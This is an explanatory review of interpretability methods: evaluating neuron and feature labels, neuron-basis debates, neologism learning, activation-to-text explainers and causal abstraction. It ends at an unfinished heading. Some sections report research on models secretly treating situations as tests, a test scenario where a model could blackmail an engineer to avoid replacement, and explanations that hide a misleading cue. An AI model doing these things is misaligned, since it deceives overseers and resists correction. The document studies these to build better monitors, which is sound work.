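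Detection and fuzzing became popular largely because they are cheap. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), scoring 1.5 million features with these two tests costs about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods, and the results correlate with simulation scores at 0.61. Scores for an individual feature can still differ widely. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a feature of Gemma 2 9B that scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A judge in a fuzzing test only has to recognise tokens that are already marked, whereas simulation requires finding them among all the others and correctly predicting their relative strengths.

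### A label that fits the best examples

The following activations are invented. The three strongest examples are "violin", "cello" and "harp", so a language model labels the feature "musical instruments".

| Word | Activation | Prediction from the label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| violin | 9 | active | correct |
| cello | 8 | active | correct |
| harp | 8 | active | correct |
| rope | 3 | inactive | false negative |
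| varnish | 3 | inactive | false negative |
| sawdust | 2 | inactive | false negative |
| trumpet | 0 | active | false positive |
| saxophone | 0 | active | false positive |
| Tuesday | 0 | inactive | correct |
| river | 0 | inactive | correct |
| tax | 0 | inactive | correct |

Suppose the test set contains the three strongest examples and three random words, "Tuesday", "river" and "tax". All six predictions are correct. If the judge predicts 1 for instruments and 0 for everything else, the simulation score, which is a correlation, is 0.997. On all eleven words it drops to 0.53, and balanced accuracy is 55%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

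The short test misses the false positives because any particular instrument is rare in random text. To find them, a researcher has to write or look up text that fits the label, such as sentences about trumpets. To find false negatives, the researcher has to search for text that activates the feature but doesn't fit the label, including text with moderate activations. The first search gives the precision, which is the share of cases fitting the label in which the feature is active, here 3 out of 5. (This is the usual statistical sense of precision, which differs from Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure based on log-probability.) The second gives the recall, which is the share of active cases that fit the label, here 3 out of 6.

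"Things found in a violin maker's workshop" would be a better label, and "chisel" might refute it. No row of the table could refute "words that matter to the topic", because a judge might accept or reject any of them. Labels that end in "and related words" have a milder form of this fault, because a judge could count rope as related to harps. A vague label can still get a numerical score, but the score partly measures how the judge interprets the label.

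The scores used to evaluate explanations can also be insensitive to mistakes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes testing a score by removing a concept's label from many of the examples that contain the concept, or adding it to many that don't. A useful score should fall in both cases, but many common scores hardly changed.

### The tests of 2021 and 2023

The best-known warning about top examples came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), a study of the language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, and found a different pattern in each source of text. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described characters taking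 things out of briefcases and pockets.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets had been chosen for strong activations and which were random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But across four collections of text, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Patterns also appeared about as often for directions chosen at random in the space of activations, in 82% of their sets.

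BERT represents similar sentences by similar activations, and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region are therefore likely to resemble each other, so a clear pattern among the top ten sentences from one collection is almost guaranteed and is very weak evidence about what the direction represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some patterns that held in more than one collection. In a single collection, between 23% and 30% of the word–neuron pairs they checked showed the word becoming steadily more or less frequent as the activation rose, but only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages.

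Their "neurons" were the 768 numbers in BERT's final representation of a sentence, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to neurons inside an MLP layer. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that MLP neurons that promote a particular next token may avoid the illusion, especially when the examples come from a varied collection. It also notes that the illusion could return if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text.

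Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited OpenAI's neuron labels in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of the whole set. For each label, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted it. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether that text fitted the label.

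Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels carried some information, since the real pairs had a combined score of 0.56, compared with zero when labels were paired with randomly chosen neurons. Huang and colleagues excluded ambiguous sentences, which probably raised the scores of the vaguer labels. Simulation scores had almost no correlation with audit scores (−0.1), although the sample contained only high simulation scores, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

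They explained how a poor label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. If a share p of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

When p is one in 10,000, the test will miss the mistake about 1,999 times out of 2,000. The audit easily detects it because half the sentences that GPT-3.5 writes for this label should contain "2001".

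A probe trained on 16 neurons with similar labels reached 0.73, only slightly better than the 0.69 reached by a probe trained on 16 random neurons. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the model used the neurons as the labels suggested. With prompts like "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's activation with its value from a run on a different year. If that neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match the other run. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

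### What later tests found

Van der Ben and colleagues tested how the scores given to feature labels vary with the text collection, the random choice of activating examples, the model that writes the labels and the wording of the labels. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random choice of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the ten best features under one choice had no reliable overlap with the ten best under another. Rewording the labels had little effect on simulation or detection scores but a large effect on fuzzing scores. A high average score can therefore be repeatable even when nobody can say with confidence which individual features have good labels.

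Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well a simple rule can do in a fuzzing test without the label. The data came from Neuronpedia, a public website with features and labels for several models. In passages that activate the feature, Neuronpedia's software marks the strongly active tokens, 1.9 on average. In the other passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens, which is usually larger and averages 3.6. A rule that is given the fixed number and answers "yes" whenever the number of marked tokens differs from it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

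Neuronpedia's passages have a similar weakness in simulation tests. The website cuts most of them so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the rest gives a correlation of 0.732 without using the label.

The language models did not seem to use the number of marks, and Chen did not find that published rankings of features were wrong. But a balanced accuracy of 0.838 is weak evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label can do better. Chen proposes counting a label's score as evidence only if it beats every such rule on the same test and the score for a label taken from another feature does not. When he cut passages at random positions, the commercial model Jev reached an average correlation of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels carry information about the features, though much less than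 the usual scores suggest.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) tests features without using labels. In its intruder test, a judge sees several passages that activate a feature and one that does not, and has to find the odd one out. Success shows that the active passages have something in common, and a badly written label can't affect the result. But the test doesn't identify what they have in common, so it supports only the weak claim that some label would fit.

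### The dispute over a second vocabulary

If neurons turned out to be easy to interpret after all, the main reason for training sparse autoencoders would disappear. In October 2026 Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that this is largely the case. He had helped to start OpenAI's labelling project, which by its most generous measure found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In early audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and between 2% and 4% are not yet understood. (A neuron has two poles because its activation can be positive or negative.)

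Cammarata says that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. One famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that they share (*Media Monitor* 2026, citing *MIT Technology Review*). He attributes most other odd combinations to neurons whose responses extended to related patterns during training. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

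This account could become hard to refute, because people with enough ingenuity can find a link between almost any two things. It is more testable as a claim about training, where the neuron should first respond to one of the two things and then expand to the other through intermediate steps. Researchers can check this with copies of the network saved during training. Cammarata followed some of the least legible neurons in a retrained image model and reports that they grew into "reasonable, adjacent territory", but researchers would still have to specify in advance what counts as adjacent. He also acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single job.

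The technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives more definite results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues also traced which neurons drive a given neuron and which use its output, and found that most neurons had either a single role or one role that far outweighed the others.

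The study also tested the labels. Given only a neuron's label, a judge could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was ablated, activations simulated from its label undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. A language model also used the labels to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The 95% accuracy is less impressive, because random text seldom contains near misses. A label can pass that test and still omit something unusual, and the study describes a Colorado neuron with a rare second role for tornadoes.

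Other groups have reached similar conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It promotes the word "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic from its inputs alone. Its automated label, which is based on those inputs, doesn't mention the name. In the sampled cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

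Several researchers were unconvinced by Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-wrote the 2023 audit, said it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that the field understands less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

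inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 models, again allowing the loss to rise by 2.9%. The share of neurons that a model needs falls as models grow, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed for each token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's own test had left one always-active block of neurons untouched, and counting that block raises the share that its model keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. These figures do not refute the claim that most neurons have one job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. They do count against the idea that sparsity makes a large model easy to read, since nobody can follow 286,000 neurons for a single token.

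*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes the objection closest to that of Bolukbasi and colleagues. It argues that the results depend heavily on which texts Goodfire examined, because interpretability matters most for surprising behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post proposes testing the labels on gibberish, strings known to make models malfunction, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and random sequences whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes checking whether people learn more about the model's behaviour from the explanation than from reading the prompt.

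Goodfire's experiment with newly written text answers part of this objection, because text that a language model wrote from the labels produced strong activations, even though it was outside the corpus the researchers had searched. This is evidence against false positives, at least for that kind of text. The experiment can't reveal false negatives. A neuron that responds strongly to text about Colorado might also respond to a jailbreak prompt or a string of nonsense, and testing it only on text about Colorado wouldn't show this.

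## New words and explanations written by the model itself

A label for a neuron or feature is useful only if English has a phrase for what it responds to. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that English often has no such phrase and that researchers should invent new words. In later experiments, researchers added new words to a model and then asked it what they meant. Others have trained models to describe activations in free text. Explanations written by a model are easy to read, but the model may have made them up.

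### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. Their main examples come from board games. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in the second game surprised expert players. If a general pattern lay behind that move, people have not yet worked it out. In chess, Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players and taught them to four top grandmasters. The lessons could have failed, so their success is evidence that the concepts were real and that people could learn them.

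A useful word also has the right level of detail. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would almost never apply, while "thing" applies to everything. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim compare the chair word to a complete mechanistic account of a network, and "thing" to tests of only inputs and outputs. They also hope new words will discourage wishful thinking. Writing "sentiment_M" (M for machine) for what a "sentiment neuron" tracks reminds researchers that it may differ from what people call sentiment.

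Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap between human and machine concepts will probably widen as models improve, rather than close by itself as some people expect, because a system that outperforms people does things that people do not yet know how to do. Others think that existing words are enough if the description is long enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that an English description may exist for any concept, which makes a new word only an abbreviation. They object mainly that the description would be cumbersome. Without the word "house", nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

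The premise is also hard to test. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect careful inspection to reveal differences even where people and machines seem to share a concept. A defender of the premise could therefore dismiss any apparent agreement by saying nobody had looked carefully enough.

A new word might also not refer to anything stable. Like any definition, "sentiment_M is whatever this neuron responds to" predicts nothing without a further claim, such as that the word will have the same effect in new sentences and in combination with other words. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied a BERT neuron whose pattern changed from one collection of text to another, and a new name for that neuron would have hidden the change.

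### Teaching a model one word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. A language model begins by looking up each token in a table, which holds one list of numbers per token, called its embedding. Neologism learning adds one entry to this table:

1. Add a new token, say "zib", and start it off with the embedding of an unrelated word such as "accurate" or "single".
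2. Have a stronger model answer a set of questions in a way that shows the concept, for instance in a single sentence. Keep ordinary answers to the same questions for comparison.
3. Add a request with the new word to each question, as in "How do I get promoted? Give me a zib answer."
4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else in the model, until the single-sentence answers become more probable and the ordinary ones less probable.
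5. Ask the model what the word means.

The training loss in step 4 has two parts. One falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the ordinary answer, and the other falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable than it was before training. Each simple concept had 2,100 training examples, drawn from 700 questions.

Because all the other weights stay frozen, the model behaves exactly as before on any prompt without the new word. In this respect the word resembles a conservative definition. Freezing the weights also means that the word can only elicit abilities the model already had. Training will find some embedding for any set of examples, so the empirical claim is that the word will produce the same behaviour on questions outside that set.

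Hewitt and colleagues checked this on 100 new questions, measuring how much of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers the word reproduced:

share of the gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2. A word that brought the average down to 15.8 would close (42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2), or 65%, of the gap. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. The word for long answers closed the least, at 36%. On four of five more complex concepts, such as words related to islands, the new word did about as well as the full English description used to produce the training answers.

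In a separate experiment, Hewitt and colleagues jointly trained a word for short answers, a word for answers with more numbers, and a word for answers to which Gemini, a larger Google model, assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. When the prompt contained only the Gemini word, 67% of the answers met its criterion, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. Adding the word for numbers cut this to 24%, although using examples instead did even worse, at 11%. Some loss was likely because the researchers had chosen concepts that conflict, but the Gemini word's effect clearly depends on the words around it.

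These experiments offer less support for the claim that human vocabulary is inadequate. "Short", "wrong" and "flattering" are already English words, so most of the tests show that a new word can convey a human concept to a model. Teaching people a machine concept is harder, and only the Gemini word comes close to naming something people have no word for.

### Asking the model what the word means

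The training included no definitions of the new words. When Hewitt and colleagues asked about a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma described such answers as having "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, they devised plug-in evaluation, which replaces the new word in the prompt with the model's description and measures whether the prompt still produces the behaviour.

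For each word, they asked Gemma twelve questions, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the answers into one instruction. They also asked for synonyms and tried each one in the sentence "Give me a … answer." The table shows the share of the gap that each version closed.

| Concept | New word | Model's description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
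| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions did nearly as well as the words, which supports the view that ordinary English is enough, at least for concepts as simple as these. The exception was "like". Its description closed only 32% of the gap, even though the concept is easy to express in English as "use the word 'like' a lot".

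A description can also score as high as the new word without accurately describing what the word does. For wrong answers, the condensed description included instructions to give a randomly chosen word or a random string of characters. It raised the average wrongness score from 1.3 to about 9.3 out of 10, while the new word reached about 7.8. Random characters count as a wrong answer, but the description is false if the word makes Gemma write fluent, mistaken answers instead. A stricter test would check the description's other predictions, such as misspellings and unfinished sentences, against the answers the word produces.

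A successful description also doesn't have to come from the model's knowledge of itself. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that, for the "like" word, Gemini may have picked up on how often Gemma used "like" in its replies. If so, Gemini inferred the concept as an outside observer, from samples of Gemma's behaviour, and what Gemma wrote *about* the word contributed little.

When Gemma was asked for synonyms of a new word trained on single-sentence answers, its list included "absence", "no" and "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to prompts reduced the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Most of its reply to a request for a tiramisu recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same instruction cut the median answer of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been given the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms"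 for words like this, which look unrelated to people but produce the behaviour in models. Asking for an "unrivaled" answer similarly closed 25% of the gap for flattery.

Perhaps any odd word in that sentence would shorten an answer, but "record", another supposed synonym for the single-sentence word, closed 0% of the gap, while "statement" closed 86%. Trying a few hundred unrelated words would show how unusual "lack" is. Many of the synonyms also resemble the word whose embedding the new word started from. The word for short answers began as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". The "like" word began as "single" and produced "solitary" and "lone". Repeating the training from other starting words would show how much of each list comes from the concept.

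"Lack" passes plug-in evaluation because the evaluation measures how a model responds to the word. A person told only that the new word means "lack" would not expect a four-word recipe. Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether a description helps people predict what the model will do.

### Turning activations into text

A new word is part of the model's input, while other methods produce text from the activations inside the network. That text is harder to check because nobody has a list of activations with their correct descriptions. *LatentQA* addresses this by training a language model, the decoder, on generated questions and answers about activations. The answers come from instructions in the prompt that produced the activations. If the prompt asks for a conversation about quantum mechanics, researchers can record activations from that conversation and train the decoder to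 answer questions about its topic.

Later versions, called activation oracles, are first trained on a general task, such as reproducing the text just before an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained several from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle fabricated an explanation about memorable brand names. A question can also suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked whether a model represents the user as Russian might guess yes without using the activation.

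The natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, needs neither questions nor known answers. It uses two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z, and the reconstructor turns z back into an activation ĥ. As Anthropic's plain-language summary puts it, an explanation counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction loss L, the same measure as for a sparse autoencoder, and the researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

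L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing h̄ every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Both copies first train on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, which typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The verbalizer then writes descriptions and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor can use them to closely reproduce the original activation. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions during this stage. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

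This loss does not measure whether an explanation is true. The two copies could learn a code that rebuilds activations well but means nothing to people. In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs did become garbled while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the finished versions for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French before reconstruction. The score fell only slightly, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text, though the text could still contain false statements.

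### Telling a readout from an invention

Some claims in an explanation are about the text the model is reading, so researchers can check them directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract such claims and compare them with the text. They report a "substantial" rate of false claims, which stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved.

Claims about a passage's general theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For example, the explanation for a passage on Korean historical records referred to the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", which does not appear in the passage. Claims that recurred across several of the last ten tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

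A tool that outputs only single words can fabricate less. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which reads concepts from each layer's activations through a single linear map. It can't make up a quotation, but it can still return irrelevant words, some of which a filter later removes.

Claims about what the model is planning or suspecting cannot be checked against the text, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for independent evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the explanations mentioned Russian before the prompt reached the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original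 language, and they later found such examples. This is strong evidence for the method because the hypothesis was specific and concerned something outside the network that could easily have been absent.

The researchers also edited an explanation to try to change the model's output. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line referred to a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit and its associated words with a mouse, "house" and cheese, ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. This worked about half the time, producing endings such as "a ferocious mouse". However, the added vector may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, regardless of what the model was planning.

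A second experiment avoided that problem. The prompt gave a formula that rewarded even numbers, then asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and added the resulting difference at one token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did, though the edit did not add the word "odd".

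Safety researchers also want to know whether a model is treating a situation as a test without saying so, since it might behave differently in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if an automatic grader judged that the explanation of any of them referred to a test. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. More realistic prompts lowered the share of flagged responses or left it unchanged. These results show that the measure moves in the expected direction, but a share of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested.

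The method also misses cases. In one evaluation where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the method flagged fewer responses than the model's own written remarks did, apparently because it samples only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long. Sampling more tokens would not entirely fix this, because even the explanations for tokens next to such a remark showed no sign of suspicion.

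Anthropic already builds monitors for deployed models on tools that translate activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explained that its interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less. The team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An explanation with a correct theme and false details can still point an investigator in the right direction, but a primary defence would also have to catch most of the cases that other methods miss.

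### Whether a model's explanation uses the cause of its answer

Most people who want to know why a chatbot gave an answer ask it. The network produces its explanation in a further run, after the answer. The explanation may draw on whatever caused the answer, or it may be a plausible story based on the answer alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, September 2026) proposes a standard of evidence for telling which has happened.

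The experiment introduces a known cause for the models' answers by beginning each multiple-choice question with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X is always wrong. Across 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate at which three models chose X by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline of about 22%. When asked why they had chosen X, three of the four models studied attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

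The cue could influence an explanation that never mentions it, so the omission doesn't show whether it did. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network, where three common kinds of evidence can each mislead them.

| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Those components matter for any text | Components of similar type, layer and general importance |
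| Pasting in activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run with a different cue, or with neutral text |
| A direction in the activations predicts which option the cue named | The network stores the information but does not use it here | A direction fitted in the same way to shuffled cue labels |

Each control resembles the real intervention as closely as possible but carries no information about the particular cue. Eftekharizadeh counts only the excess over the control as evidence:

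specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Δ is the size of the effect, I_C is the intervention based on the cue, and I_0 is the control. Suppose pasting in activations from a run with the cue shifts the explanation's probabilities by 5 points, and a control shifts them by 4. Only the 1-point difference is then evidence about the cue, and only if it is reliably in the predicted direction.

In the three main models, no method produced sufficient evidence when tested against its own control. The most striking case was a direction that predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. In all three repetitions, changing activations along this direction had a larger effect than changing them along a random direction of similar geometry. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The random direction was too weak a control because it didn't account for the effect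 of fitting a direction to these activations, even with meaningless labels.

The random-vector control in the experiment on rewards and penalties raises a similar doubt. A closer control would be to make an unrelated edit to the explanation, pass the edited explanation through the same reconstructor, and add the resulting difference, scaled to the same size.

Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods, controls and decision rules before looking at the test data, and analysed each test set once. Otherwise a researcher could keep trying methods until one succeeded by chance. A failure under these rules means only "not established". The claim that the cue affects the explanation by *some* route is very hard to refute, because there is always another route to test.

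The fourth model did pass on one measure, but the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts. The comparison also changed both which option the cue named and whether that option agreed with the answer. Either problem could explain the result, and Eftekharizadeh reports both alongside the pass without changing the criterion afterwards.

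## Matching an algorithm to a network, and the proof that any algorithm can match

Labels and new words describe single quantities inside a network, but researchers also want to know what procedure the network follows, for example whether it compares two objects, then two others, and then combines the results. Causal abstraction gives claims about the procedure a precise meaning. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if the two respond alike to matched interventions. This test can be demanding, but in 2025 a group of researchers proved that without limits on how the network's activations are translated into the algorithm's variables, any algorithm for a task passes the test on any network that solves the task.

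### One swap, three algorithms

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained small networks on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations in children and animals. The input is four objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does:

(x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4)

For example, the answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "false" for (A, B, C, C).

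Several algorithms solve this task. One compares each pair and then compares the two results. Another stores only the comparison of the left pair and does everything else in a single step. A third copies the first object and does all the comparing at the end. They give the same answer to every input, so nobody can tell from a network's answers which of them it follows.

An interchange intervention can distinguish them. The experimenter runs one input, the base, but replaces one stored value with the value it has on a second input, the source. For example, the base could be (A, B, C, C) and the source (D, D, E, F), which both have the answer "false".

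| Algorithm | What the swap changes | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Both equalities | Left pair goes from "different" to "same" | true |
| Left equality | Left pair goes from "different" to "same" | true |
| First object | x1 goes from A to D | false |

In the first two algorithms, the left pair now counts as matching. So does the base's right pair, so the answer becomes "true". In the third, the algorithm compares D with B, finds that they differ, and still answers "false". (A swap of the right-hand comparison would test the first algorithm further, since the second doesn't store that value.)

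To test an algorithm on a network, the researcher needs a translation τ from the network's states to the algorithm's. The algorithm A is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every input x and every matched intervention i,

τ(N_i(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x))

In words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same state as translating first and intervening on the algorithm. Exact agreement is rare in practice, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

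accuracy = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (swaps tried)

With two possible answers, guessing scores about 50%.

### Searching for a rotation

The simplest translation assigns each stored value to its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can fail with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both its inputs are 1:

h1 = 0.94x1 − 0.34x2

h2 = 0.34x1 + 0.94x2

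answer "true" if h1 + h2 > 1.8

Suppose the algorithm stores x1 and x2 separately and then checks that both are 1. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, replacing the base's first stored value with the source's should produce "true". The network's two activations are −0.34 and 0.94 on the base, and 0.60 and 1.28 on the source. Copying h1 from the source into the base gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low, so the network outputs "false" and the neuron h1 doesn't correspond to x1.

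A rotation by 20 degrees fixes this:

y1 = 0.94h1 + 0.34h2

y2 = −0.34h1 + 0.94h2

Apart from rounding, y1 equals x1 and y2 equals x2. Copying y1 from the source and rotating back gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true". The rotation is an alignment map, a function that translates activations into variables that can be swapped. It has to be reversible because the variables must be translated back into activations before the network can continue.

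Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation automatically:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of rotated coordinates that will stand for each stored value.
2. Draw pairs of base and source inputs, and use the algorithm to work out the answer after each swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate the layer's activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
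4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the algorithm's answer becomes more probable, and repeat with many pairs.
5. Measure the interchange intervention accuracy.

As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also notes in describing the method, the network and the algorithm stay fixed while the map is trained.

In a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best rotation of the first layer reached 100% for the algorithm with both equalities. A brute-force search through groups of individual neurons reached at most 60%, and the assignment of individual neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. In the same setting, the left-equality algorithm scored 90% and the first-object algorithm 52%. Geiger and colleagues measured these accuracies on the pairs used to train the rotation, which weakens the high scores as evidence of a match but strengthens the 52% as evidence against one. They also tried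 to split the coordinates for the left comparison into smaller parts, with one part holding the first object. That scored 51%, so the network seemed to store the relation without the objects.

A perfect score can leave open whether a network stores a relation between two words or the words themselves. The same study trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A rotation of BERT's activations scored 100% for an algorithm that stores whether the first word entails the second. But those coordinates could be split into parts for the individual words, with accuracies of 97% to 98%, so they were closer to storing the pair of words than the relation between them.

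Rotations also failed on most untrained networks. On small ones, the search could not raise accuracy above chance. It did better when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, because a huge random layer contains many accidental mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues took this as a sign that the method can't create entirely new behaviour from random structure.

### The theorem and its five assumptions

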